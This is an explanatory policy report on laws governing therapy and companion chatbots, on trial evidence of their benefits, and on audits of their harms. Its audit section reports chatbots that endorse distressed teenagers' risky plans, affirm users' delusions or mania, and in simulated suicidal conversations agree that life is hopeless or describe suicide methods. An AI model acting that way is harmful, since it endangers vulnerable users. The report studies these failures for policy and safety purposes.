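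California already uses something close to a conduct test for companion chatbots. State law defines them as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by keeping up a relationship over several interactions. Apart from some exceptions, the definition depends on what the software can do rather than what its maker calls it. A general assistant that responds warmly and remembers past conversations might well qualify.

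A company can't escape a conduct test by changing a slogan, but it could leave users to set up the therapy themselves. The Dresden researchers point out that simple prompts or settings can turn a general model into a personalised, humanlike character. A company could argue that whoever wrote the prompt was responsible for the result. The test also misses harmful conversations that look nothing like therapy. If a man who is becoming psychotic believes he has discovered a new law of physics, a chatbot that agrees with him could make him worse, even though it isn't treating him for anything.

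### Going by who is using it

Under a user test, the law could require a clinician's involvement for anyone with psychosis, mania or suicidal intent, or anyone under a certain age, whichever chatbot they used. This would cover the man with the new law of physics. It would also leave most users alone, which the other two tests might not do if they applied to a popular product.

The user test can still be too broad. A woman with schizophrenia may want a chatbot's help with a tax return, and it is hard to see why she should need a doctor's permission for that. A sensible test would therefore also depend on the conversation, and perhaps apply only when an at-risk user sought therapy or companionship from the chatbot, or began to discuss a delusion.

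A rule that depends on what a company knows about a user's health would miss people who hide their condition or don't know they have one. Companies could avoid the rule by never asking about psychosis, for example, since they would then have little reason to know that a user has it. They could also write terms of service that exclude unwell people and then treat everyone who clicked "agree" as healthy. Legislators could close this gap by requiring companies to look for signs of risk, but users would lose some privacy because the software would have to monitor their conversations.

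The user tests that states have enacted so far rely on the two features that are easiest to establish, age and expressed suicidal thinking. On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, which adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots and requires independent child-safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf. When a user expresses suicidal thinking, that triggers duties under the companion-chatbot laws described below. A person becoming manic is harder to identify, because they may have no document to show and may say nothing about being ill.

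### What the states have enacted

Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Far fewer have become law. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, found 18 statutes in 16 states as of 25 October. Six states had laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots, and the other 12 statutes dealt with companion chatbots. The main rules and penalties in five of those six states follow.

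| State | In force | Main rule | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users type | Up to $2,500 |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not present AI as a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, or offer AI "specifically programmed" to provide professional mental health care | Up to $15,000 |
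| Illinois | August 2025 | Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | Up to $10,000 |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Nearly the same as Illinois | No dollar amount |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Nobody may advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |

Vermont, the sixth, passed its own version of the Illinois rule in June 2026.

The Illinois rule differs from a prescription requirement, under which a doctor could prescribe an app and review the patient's progress a month later without conducting the therapy. Illinois also forbids licensed clinicians to let AI make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. On a plain reading, a clinic there could not use Limbic's Unpacked, an AI voice agent that the FDA allows under clinical supervision. Nevada similarly restricts clinicians' use of AI in direct care. Both states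 seem to rule out the arrangement that a prescription requirement would create.

The Illinois rule probably does little about general assistants. It applies to anyone who offers therapy, and a company that sells a writing and research tool can say that it doesn't. For companies outside health care, a licensing law of this type may therefore work much like a claims test. In the law's defence, it makes a named, licensed person answerable for anything sold as therapy, which gives some protection to patients who would otherwise have only a company's terms of service to rely on.

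Illinois also bars clinicians from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". This ban is hard to reconcile with any user test, because software must detect a user's despair before it can respond to it.

Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" makes the law apply to a product's design as well as its advertising. It would presumably cover an app whose developers trained it to conduct therapy sessions, even if its name didn't suggest therapy. It would probably not cover a general assistant that does the same thing when asked, since its developer built it for general use. Tennessee's law is a single sentence about advertising and representations, so a company can comply by changing how it describes its product. But it is the only one of the five laws that allows individuals to sue, through the state's consumer protection act. Because laws like Tennessee's restrict what companies may say,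 they are also open to free-speech challenges.

Utah permits mental health chatbots but sets rules for them. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI "and not a human" before use, after the user has been away for seven days, and whenever the user asks. Companies may not sell or share users' health information or use what they type to target advertising at them. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a legal defence. The law does not require a clinician at any point, so it protects users' privacy better than their safety in a crisis.

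Penalties are hard to compare because each amount applies per violation. Suppose a company in Illinois advertised an AI therapist and 1,000 people used it. The maximum penalty would be $10,000 if the regulator counted the advertisement as one violation, but $10 million if it counted every user. A large AI company could easily pay the smaller amount, while the larger one would make most start-ups leave the state.

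New York and California led a group of 12 companion chatbot laws in 11 states. By Moen's summary, these laws mainly require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for referring anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California combines a conduct test, which defines the software that counts as a companion chatbot, with a user test, which triggers the referral based on what the user says. The laws can therefore cover products whose makers make no health claims. They also require much less of a company than clinical oversight would, because a referral can be a phone number on the screen.

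Published counts of state "bans" differ. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, names Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Moen lists six states, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. Utah's law permits the products, so it makes sense that Ruder leaves it out. Moen included only laws that could be read on an official source, which may explain why Colorado and Maine are missing. A larger problem is that the word "ban" covers both Tennessee's rule about advertising and Illinois's rule about who may conduct therapy. Neither rule stops people from describing a panic attack to a general assistant.

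### California's attempt

The April 2026 version of California's SB 903 followed the Illinois model and would have prohibited psychotherapy, by AI or any other means, unless a licensed professional conducted it, according to California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026). By June, the part of the bill aimed at the public prohibited only advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, including a chatbot's own claims to be a therapist.

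Much of the June text dealt with how clinicians and clinics use AI. It would have barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions, detecting emotions, or assessing how urgently someone needed care. A licensed professional would have had to review and approve any diagnosis or treatment plan that AI produced. But the bill exempted AI tools that the FDA had authorised, when used for the authorised purpose. Unlike Illinois's law, it would therefore have let a company offer patients an AI therapist if the company first obtained FDA authorisation. The exemption would not yet have covered Unpacked, because the FDA allows its use but has not authorised it.

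The bill's sponsors were associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, a behavioural health association, and a health workers' union. They had good clinical arguments, but therapists also stand to gain from a law that reserves therapy for licensed people. Opponents included the technology group TechNet, the state's chamber of commerce, the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association, so there were health care groups on both sides.

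Legislators amended the bill again in July and August, then passed it by 74 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. In his veto message, he objected to how broad the restrictions were, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The bill would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. Newsom invited further work on protecting professional judgement without all the bill's requirements.

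The screening objection is about how clinics work and has little to do with chatbots that companies sell to the public. A future bill might therefore fare better if it kept the ban on chatbots that pose as therapists and dropped the detailed rules for clinics. AB 1979, which Newsom signed, already covers some of this. It bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals and brings health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law.

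### Five cases under the three tests

The "Psychologist" in the third case below is a real chatbot character described in CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026). It presents itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening", and it reassures users who say they are anxious or sad. The other cases are invented.

| Case | Claims test | Conduct test | User test |
|---|---|---|---|
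| A widower talks to a general assistant every night about his late wife | Not covered | Covered only if the assistant starts using therapy techniques | Not covered unless he shows signs of risk, such as suicidal thoughts |
| An adult with mild depression uses a chatbot app whose maker claims that it treats depression | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| An anxious adult confides in the "Psychologist" character | Covered if the title counts as a claim by the company | Probably covered | Not covered |
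| A woman in a manic episode uses a stress-management chatbot to plan a business at 3 a.m. | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A 15-year-old has a romantic relationship with a companion chatbot | Not covered | Covered only if the test includes companionship | Covered |

The depression app and the manic episode show that a claims test can be a poor match for risk. It could require a mildly depressed adult to go through a clinician to use an app that may help, while leaving the woman planning her business with no oversight. The test still has a use, because a company that charges for a depression treatment should have to prove that it works, however low the risk. But proof of benefit and protection from harm are separate aims, and a legislator who wants both will probably need more than one test.

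The 15-year-old is the easiest case for a user test, since a company can try to verify age. The "Psychologist" is a harder case than it looks. Its title would mislead some people, but a company could rename the character "Good Listener" and leave its replies unchanged. The claims test would then no longer apply, although the result of a conduct test would not change.

The widower is the hardest case. His conversations may comfort him, and grief is not in itself a disorder. A broad conduct test could cut him off from the assistant, or make it change the subject whenever he mentioned his wife. A claims test would not protect him even if he began to write about joining her. A user test would not restrict his conversations before then, and would require someone to act once he did, but only if the developer had built the assistant to recognize what he meant.

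## Judging the evidence of benefit, with and without a clinician

People lose little from a rule that keeps them away from chatbots if chatbots do nothing for distress. But if chatbots help, the rule deprives them of that help, and its supporters have to show that it prevents harm or makes the help work better. Judging the benefit therefore means finding out whether people improve because of the chatbot, and whether they improve more when a clinician is involved.

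Whether clinicians add to the benefit matters as much as whether there is a benefit. If they add nothing, requiring their oversight can only exclude people. That may be worthwhile for those a chatbot would harm, but everyone else whom the requirement delays or turns away loses out.

### The Therabot trial

Jacobson's team at Dartmouth has been developing Therabot since 2019, with training material based on accepted methods of psychotherapy. For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, which tested Therabot, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the participants as diagnosed, but according to the registry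 entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, they qualified through their answers to standard questionnaires.

The entry also excludes people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, so the results don't apply to them, though they are among the users legislators worry about most.

The researchers gave Therabot to 106 participants and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks. For the next four weeks, the prompts stopped but users could still talk to it. People who used the app sent 260 messages on average and spent about six hours on it. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were getting no other treatment.

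Dartmouth reported that after eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety, while concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19% in the eating disorder group. These percentages compare users with themselves at the start, and people who join a trial when they feel bad often improve anyway. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire with a maximum of 27 points, the average score fell by 7.93 points in the Therabot group and 4.22 points in the waiting-list group, so a little over half of the improvement also happened without the chatbot. The difference of 3.7 points is still a good result for eight weeks of text messages.

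Jacobson, the trial's senior author, compared the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". No group in the trial received that therapy, so the comparison depends on other studies with other patients. Heinz and colleagues themselves called for trials against in-person therapy and against an active control, a comparison group that also gets something to do.

MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that staff were ready to step in throughout and that Jacobson personally monitored all the messages. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so staff intervened about once in every 940 messages, or about once for every four people given the app. At the same rate per person,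 100,000 users would need some 26,000 interventions in eight weeks.

At least 78 of the 106 people given Therabot had none of these interventions, so these probably contributed little to the average improvement. The improvement could have come from the conversations, the daily prompts, or the expectation of getting better. But every user had the same monitoring, and nobody knows what would have happened in those 28 cases without it. More than a year later, Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeated the researchers' warning that generative AI without clinician oversight can become dangerous to users in a crisis. The researchers had read the transcripts, so their judgement is informed, but the trial didn't test it.

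### What a waiting list leaves out

A waiting list is a fair comparison for people who would otherwise get no help, but many people would instead use ChatGPT, which is free. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) included ChatGPT as a comparison in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. One group used ChatMind, an app whose chatbot leads structured sessions of solution-focused therapy, a brief approach built around goals and small next steps. A second group had unstructured conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The third got nothing during the three-week trial. The analysis covered 147 adults, none in psychiatric treatment.

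PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than in the group that got nothing. The two chatbots differed by only 0.19 points.

Suppose a woman starts with a score of 12, which counts as moderate depression. If her score changed by each group's average, she would end up as follows.

| What she does for three weeks | Score at the end | ChatMind's advantage over it |
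|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 | 2.7 points |
| Talks to ChatGPT | 10.2 | 0.2 points |
| Uses ChatMind | 10.0 | |

ChatMind's maker could truthfully advertise the 2.7 points. But if the woman would otherwise have talked to ChatGPT, the app gains her only 0.2 points, less than a tenth of the advertised figure. A waiting-list trial can't show this, because it has no group doing what she would have done without the app. Kuta's team even asked the untreated group not to use any chatbot for psychological help, which kept the comparison clean but removed an option that almost everyone has.

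The trial was a small pilot, and more than a third of those analysed never completed the final questionnaire. ChatMind could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 points better than ChatGPT to 2.2 points worse, so the result doesn't prove that the two are equivalent. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some came from a wellness app owned by ChatMind's parent company. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. Neither reached 3.3 points on the PHQ-9, a common threshold for a change that matters to patients. Therabot's advantage over its waiting list did exceed that threshold.

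If a law required a prescription for ChatMind, the woman would lose almost no benefit, since she could use ChatGPT instead. If the law also covered general assistants and she had no other help, she might lose a benefit of about 2.5 points, assuming the pilot's estimate of the effect is roughly right.

A longer trial with an active control found no clear benefit for depression or anxiety. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of 400 people from racial and ethnic minorities in the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. The researchers offered half of them a generative chatbot for maternal health and the other half monthly children's books. After a year, the chatbot group's depression scores were 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 and its anxiety scores were 0.10 points higher on a similar questionnaire. Both differences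 could easily be due to chance.

Even allowing for uncertainty, the depression result makes an average benefit of much more than one point unlikely. But the trial tested a general maternal health chatbot and did not require participants to be distressed, so many probably had little room to improve. The trial is better evidence against giving chatbots to everyone in a group than against offering them to people who are depressed. Heavier users were also more anxious, though this may be because anxious parents asked more questions.

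### Pooling the trials

Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a November 2026 meta-analysis, which combined the results of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. On average, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations more than the control conditions did. A standard deviation measures how widely participants' scores spread, and in Kuta's sample 0.21 of one would be about 1.2 points on the PHQ-9. The result was barely significant by the usual statistical test, and it was not significant under a stricter method of calculating the uncertainty. The reduction in anxiety was smaller, at 0.14 standard deviations, and not significant.

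Most of the trials were poor. The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. Few followed people for more than three months, and most reported little about safety.

Yesil's headline is fair if it isn't read as proof that the chatbots don't work. Even the stricter calculation is compatible both with no benefit for depression and with a benefit of nearly half a standard deviation.

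Other recent reviews give larger figures for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* finds a benefit of 0.40 across ten trials, with practically no effect on anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* finds 0.46 across 11 trials, but its uncertainty range runs from a very large benefit to a slight harm. The reviews disagree partly because they count different products. The second includes an early trial of the scripted chatbot Woebot, and the trial results became noticeably more consistent when the reviewers excluded it.

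The choice of comparison group seems to matter here too. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials in university students, groups the trials by what the control group received. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.44 compared with no intervention or an undemanding one, but showed no reliable benefit over another program that also held a conversation. This last result comes from just two comparisons, both testing an older rule-based program called MYLO, so it is weak evidence alone, though it is consistent with Kuta's pilot.

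Chatbots have become better at conversation, but pooled results don't yet show a clearly larger effect on symptoms. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* lists an earlier meta-analysis of 32 trials, whose search ended in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The average benefit for depression was 0.29, slightly above the new figure for generative chatbots. The two sets of trials differ in too many ways to conclude that the newer software is worse. In the newer review, users found generative tools more engaging and empathetic than rule-based ones, which may affect how long people keep using them.

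It is also unclear whether the benefit lasts. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which chatbots had no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months later. Short-term relief is still worth having, especially if it's free, but it is a poor reason to leave someone with recurrent depression on a chatbot alone.

Studies without a control group can't fill these gaps. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) follows 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year of ordinary use. Long follow-up of real users is valuable, but people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. Dropout can also leave few users to measure. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a study of the voice and text chatbot Clare, the post-treatment sample was down to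 21 people, and those who stayed were likely to be the ones who found the chatbot useful.

The clinical usefulness and safety of general-purpose models, the kind behind assistants such as ChatGPT, are also uncertain in mental health care, according to *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026).

### Companions and loneliness

People mainly expect companion chatbots to reduce loneliness, and the best evidence that they do concerns the minutes after a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, compared talking to an AI companion with talking to another person, watching YouTube videos and other activities. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching videos did. Feeling heard seemed to account for much of the effect.

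The same team also followed people for a week and again found that the companion reduced loneliness. This is encouraging, but novelty could still play a part after a week. People could also feel relief after each conversation without becoming less lonely, just as someone with a bad back may feel better every morning after taking ibuprofen without the back improving.

Evidence covering several weeks is harder to use. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, but they gave everyone a chatbot and varied how people used it, so the trial is better evidence about dependence than about whether having a chatbot relieves loneliness.

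There is some reason to doubt that the short-term relief leads to lasting benefit. *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026), an article in the consumer group Public Citizen's newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, describes the views of three psychologists who think that chatbots can only partly replace people. They argue that a chatbot can't give its user the satisfaction of "being chosen" or the benefits of making sacrifices for someone else. This may well be true of friendship, but it matters less to a housebound man who has nobody to make sacrifices for and would realistically be watching television instead.

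Based on this evidence, a clinician asked to prescribe a companion would know little about its benefits beyond the first week. There is even less evidence that the clinician's involvement would make the companion work better.

### What human guidance adds

No published trial appears to have given people the same generative chatbot with and without human supervision. The closest evidence comes from internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients work through lessons and exercises online. This treatment is called guided when a therapist or coach regularly messages or calls the patient, and unguided when the patient works alone.

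Researchers can use individual patients' records from these trials to check whether guidance helps some patients more than others, which a trial's overall average can hide. For *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021) obtained records from 39 trials with 9,751 participants. Guided and unguided treatment both worked better than the control conditions. At the end of treatment, guided patients scored 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 than unguided ones, but the researchers found no evidence of a difference at six and 12 months after the trials began.

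The initial severity of people's depression most affected whether guidance was worthwhile. People with mild symptoms (scores of 5 to 9) did nearly as well alone, while those who scored above 9 generally did better with a guide. This supports tying human involvement to severity rather than requiring it for everyone who feels low.

People with more severe depression may still benefit from access to unguided software. Karyotaki, Riper and colleagues (2017), in *Efficacy of Self-guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in the Treatment of Depressive Symptoms*, pooled the records of 3,876 people from 13 trials of unguided courses. The courses beat the control conditions, and the researchers found no sign that the benefit depended on how depressed people were at the start. So a person with fairly severe depression probably does best with a guided course, less well with the same course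 unguided, and worst with no course.

If a clinician is available, requiring clinical oversight moves a person from using the AI alone to using it with a clinician. If the person must wait six months for an appointment, the requirement leaves them with neither until then. The same rule could therefore help patients in a well-staffed clinic and hurt patients in a county with no psychiatrist.

Guidance also differs from a prescription. In these trials it meant regular contact during treatment, and in some the guides were trained coaches or students who were not qualified clinicians. A prescription doesn't guarantee that contact, as Rejoyn's design shows. The trials therefore don't show that requiring a prescription would bring the same benefit.

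Guides help people keep going with a course. In *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression*, Furukawa, Suganuma and colleagues (2021) tried to identify which components of internet CBT courses matter, and found that fewer people dropped out when they had both human and automated encouragement. Chatbot users could also benefit from such support. In Kuta's pilot, 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, against 62% of the ChatGPT group.

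It is hard to predict whether a human guide would add as much to a chatbot as to a set of online lessons. A chatbot already answers questions and gives encouragement, so there may be less left for a person to do. But people may persist mainly because they know someone will notice if they stop, in which case encouragement from software would not replace a human guide. The internet therapy trials can't show which is true. They also usually excluded people at high risk of suicide, for whom a clinician's main contribution might be safety.

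A trial could settle much of this question. The psychologist Robert Levenson, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, wants studies that compare human practitioners and AI working alone, and suspects that the two together might do better than either. To inform a decision about requiring clinical oversight, a useful trial would randomise people to the same chatbot with no human support, with a weekly message from a coach, or with a clinician who reads the transcripts.

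Jacobson would presumably object to the group without support, since he considers the risks of unsupervised AI "currently unacceptably high". But researchers could recruit people who already use a chatbot alone and randomly offer some of them supervision. Nobody in this trial would have less protection than before. It would also measure what supervision adds to existing use, which a legislator needs to know.

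### How much proof to ask for before sale

Abrams spoke for Public Citizen at the November 2025 meeting of the FDA's outside advisers (*Testimony to FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee*). The group wants the FDA to require at least two well-designed randomised trials, supporting both safety and effectiveness, before a company may market a psychotherapy chatbot. *Worst Pills, Best Pills* suggests that the trials might compare the chatbot with therapy from a licensed professional or with drug treatment.

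The demand resembles the FDA's traditional standard for new drugs and is stricter than what the agency has required of earlier software. For example, the FDA cleared Rejoyn after a single main trial that narrowly missed its target. A second trial guards against a lucky result in the first, a real danger when most existing trials are small and biased. Requiring one would also discourage companies from selling a treatment based on a single pilot study with their own users.

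Developers can reply that trials are too slow for software that changes so quickly. Kuta's team tested ChatGPT between late 2024 and early 2025, when it ran mainly on GPT-4o. By the time their paper came out in April 2026, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to newer models. The maternal health trial enrolled its first participants in October 2023 and follow-up ended in December 2025, but its results became public only this autumn. According to Mondaq, the FDA acknowledged at the November 2025 meeting that procedures designed for static devices are hard to apply to AI that changes quickly.

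The reply is stronger against long trials than against short ones. Participants in Kuta's pilot used the chatbots for only three weeks, and most of the delay came afterwards, in analysis and publication. A company that submits results straight to a regulator could avoid much of that delay. It could also keep enrolling people as it updates the model, and check whether those who got the new version did as well as those who got the old one. But it can't shorten the twelve-month follow-up needed to find out whether people are still better after a year.

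Trials of older models still provide some evidence about new ones. If several generations of chatbot all produce a small short-term benefit for depression, the next one probably will too, unless its developer has changed how it responds to distress. Safety is less predictable, because one change to the model could make it more likely to agree with a delusion without affecting average depression scores.

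The number of trials may matter less than what they compare. Two good trials against a waiting list would satisfy a literal reading of Public Citizen's demand, but they might not compare the product with a free assistant. That comparison is expensive because it needs many participants. By the usual statistical conventions, a trial needs about 70 people in each group to detect a benefit of 0.47 standard deviations, which was ChatMind's advantage over no treatment. Detecting an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations over ChatGPT would take about 400 in each group, plus replacements for dropouts. A start-up might struggle to pay for two such trials, though a large AI company would not.

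Public Citizen suggests comparisons with a therapist or a drug, which suit a product marketed as a replacement for one of them. They would be a harsh test for an app meant for people who have access to neither. A trial comparing that app with ChatGPT would show whether it is worth paying for, and a trial of the app with and without a clinician would show whether it should require a prescription.

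## Judging the evidence of harm and finding who is at risk

A contraindication specifies who should avoid a treatment, so proof that chatbots sometimes hurt people isn't enough to write one. Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot and it makes 100 of them seriously worse. If the harm is random, a clinician has no reason to turn any particular person away, and the developer should fix the chatbot instead. But if 80 of the 100 are among the 1,000 users who have schizophrenia, excluding that 1% of users would prevent 80% of the harm.

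To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers have to compare harm inside a group with harm outside it. They also need to know how the group would have fared without the chatbot, because people with schizophrenia often get worse for other reasons. Randomised trials could show both, but few have monitored harm. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a systematic review in which only two trials explicitly monitored adverse events. The Therabot trial monitored harm but excluded several of the groups that matter most here. Most of the evidence therefore comes from weaker kinds of study.

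### Tests with invented patients

A researcher can test how a chatbot treats someone in crisis without endangering anyone by posing as that person. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to support two bad ideas from each teenager. He reports that the chatbots endorsed the ideas in 19 of 60 cases, but his breakdowns by chatbot and by idea each add up to 20.

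Nine of the ten chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without speaking to another person. Four supported a manic boy's plan to leave school and start a street mission, but none supported his plan to try cocaine. Three endorsed the girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", a euphemism for suicide that they may not have recognised. The chatbots mostly responded well to obvious dangers and did worst when a bad idea sounded like self-care.

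Clark didn't put similar proposals to the chatbots while posing as an adult or a healthy teenager, so his study can't show that distressed teenagers get worse replies than other users. The evidence that products differ is better. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, presented 25 chatbots with cases of teenagers facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. Two paediatricians, who did not know which chatbot had written each response, judged 83% of responses from general assistants appropriate, compared with 22% from companion chatbots. General assistants referred the teenager to a specific source of help in 73% of conversations, while companion chatbots did so in 11%.

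Both studies are from 2025, and chatbots change quickly. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested products available to the public between May and July 2026. A language model played six suicidal characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model then flagged harmful behaviour in the chatbots' replies, such as agreeing that a situation was hopeless or describing a method of suicide.

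| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The failures therefore persisted into the summer of 2026, but they were much more common in some models than in others. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 produced at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations. Recognising a crisis did not guarantee a safe reply, since Grok recognised it in 85% of conversations and still did badly. An OpenAI model judged the replies, which may have favoured GPT-5.5, but this is unlikely to explain gaps this wide. Developers have since released newer models, and *AI and Suicide Prevention*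 (2026) cautions that any published audit describes a single moment.

All six of Liao's characters were suicidal, so this audit can't show whether suicidal users fare worse than others. It also doesn't show that young users are at greater risk, and the worst result came when the "Bully Cheerleader" talked to the widow.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, came closer to the evidence needed for a contraindication because they included healthy users for comparison. They simulated users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or an insecure attachment style. Each wanted something from the chatbot, such as agreement with a belief or help with a risky plan. Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, replies were most concerning for users with psychosis or mania and least concerning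 for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Healthy users who wanted similar things got safer replies than the vulnerable users.

Encouragement that may be harmless to a healthy woman with a business idea can feed the overconfidence of a woman who is manic. Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most quickly in mania and psychosis.

The differences between chatbots were large here too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received close to the safest possible rating whatever the user's condition, and Grok 4 scored worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. If some chatbots can respond safely to a simulated user with psychosis, psychosis may be a reason to avoid particular chatbots rather than all of them.

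The simulated users in this audit were told to provoke failures, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Clinicians' ratings agreed only moderately with the automated ones, though clinicians agreed even less with each other. The audit also doesn't measure whether bad replies harm people. *SimAI* (2026), which ran its own simulations of vulnerable users, notes that such tests describe how a model behaves, not what happens to real patients.

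### Counting users in distress

OpenAI has evidence that outside researchers lack, because it can analyse what its users type. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentages of users who showed signs of trouble in a given week. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, according to a statement by OpenAI's chief executive reported in Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis*, so these percentages represent large numbers of people.

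| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. OpenAI also says that its system flags some people by mistake and that, because the problems are so rare, small changes in method can change the figures substantially.

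The figures can't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, because many people in any group of 800 million would be in crisis in a given week even without chatbots. If three men told ChatGPT that aircraft were stealing their thoughts, OpenAI's estimate would count each of them once, whatever effect ChatGPT had on them. The first might have believed it for years and be no worse for saying so. The second might have come to believe it more firmly over a month of conversations in which ChatGPT agreed with him. The third might have taken ChatGPT's advice and seen a doctor.

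To measure an effect, researchers would need to follow people from before they started using ChatGPT, or compare users with similar people who don't use it. A rising percentage wouldn't prove an effect, since more people who were already ill might have signed up.

The estimates are still useful for judging scale. If ChatGPT worsened the symptoms of one in a hundred of the 560,000, that would be 5,600 people. A requirement that covered every user would, by the same estimates, affect about 1,400 people for each one who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

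OpenAI also reported that clinicians it recruited found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the type of problem. Like the outside audits, this comparison measured the replies, not how users fared afterwards.

Reassuring company figures need the same care. Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, wrote for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that more than 1.5 million people had used the scripted chatbot and the company had detected no serious adverse events. Among so many people seeking help, some would surely have been hospitalised or attempted suicide whatever software they used. The company probably detected none of these events because it could learn so little about users' lives, even though its safety programme was more thorough than most.

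### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the four-week OpenAI and MIT trial. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voice styles, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

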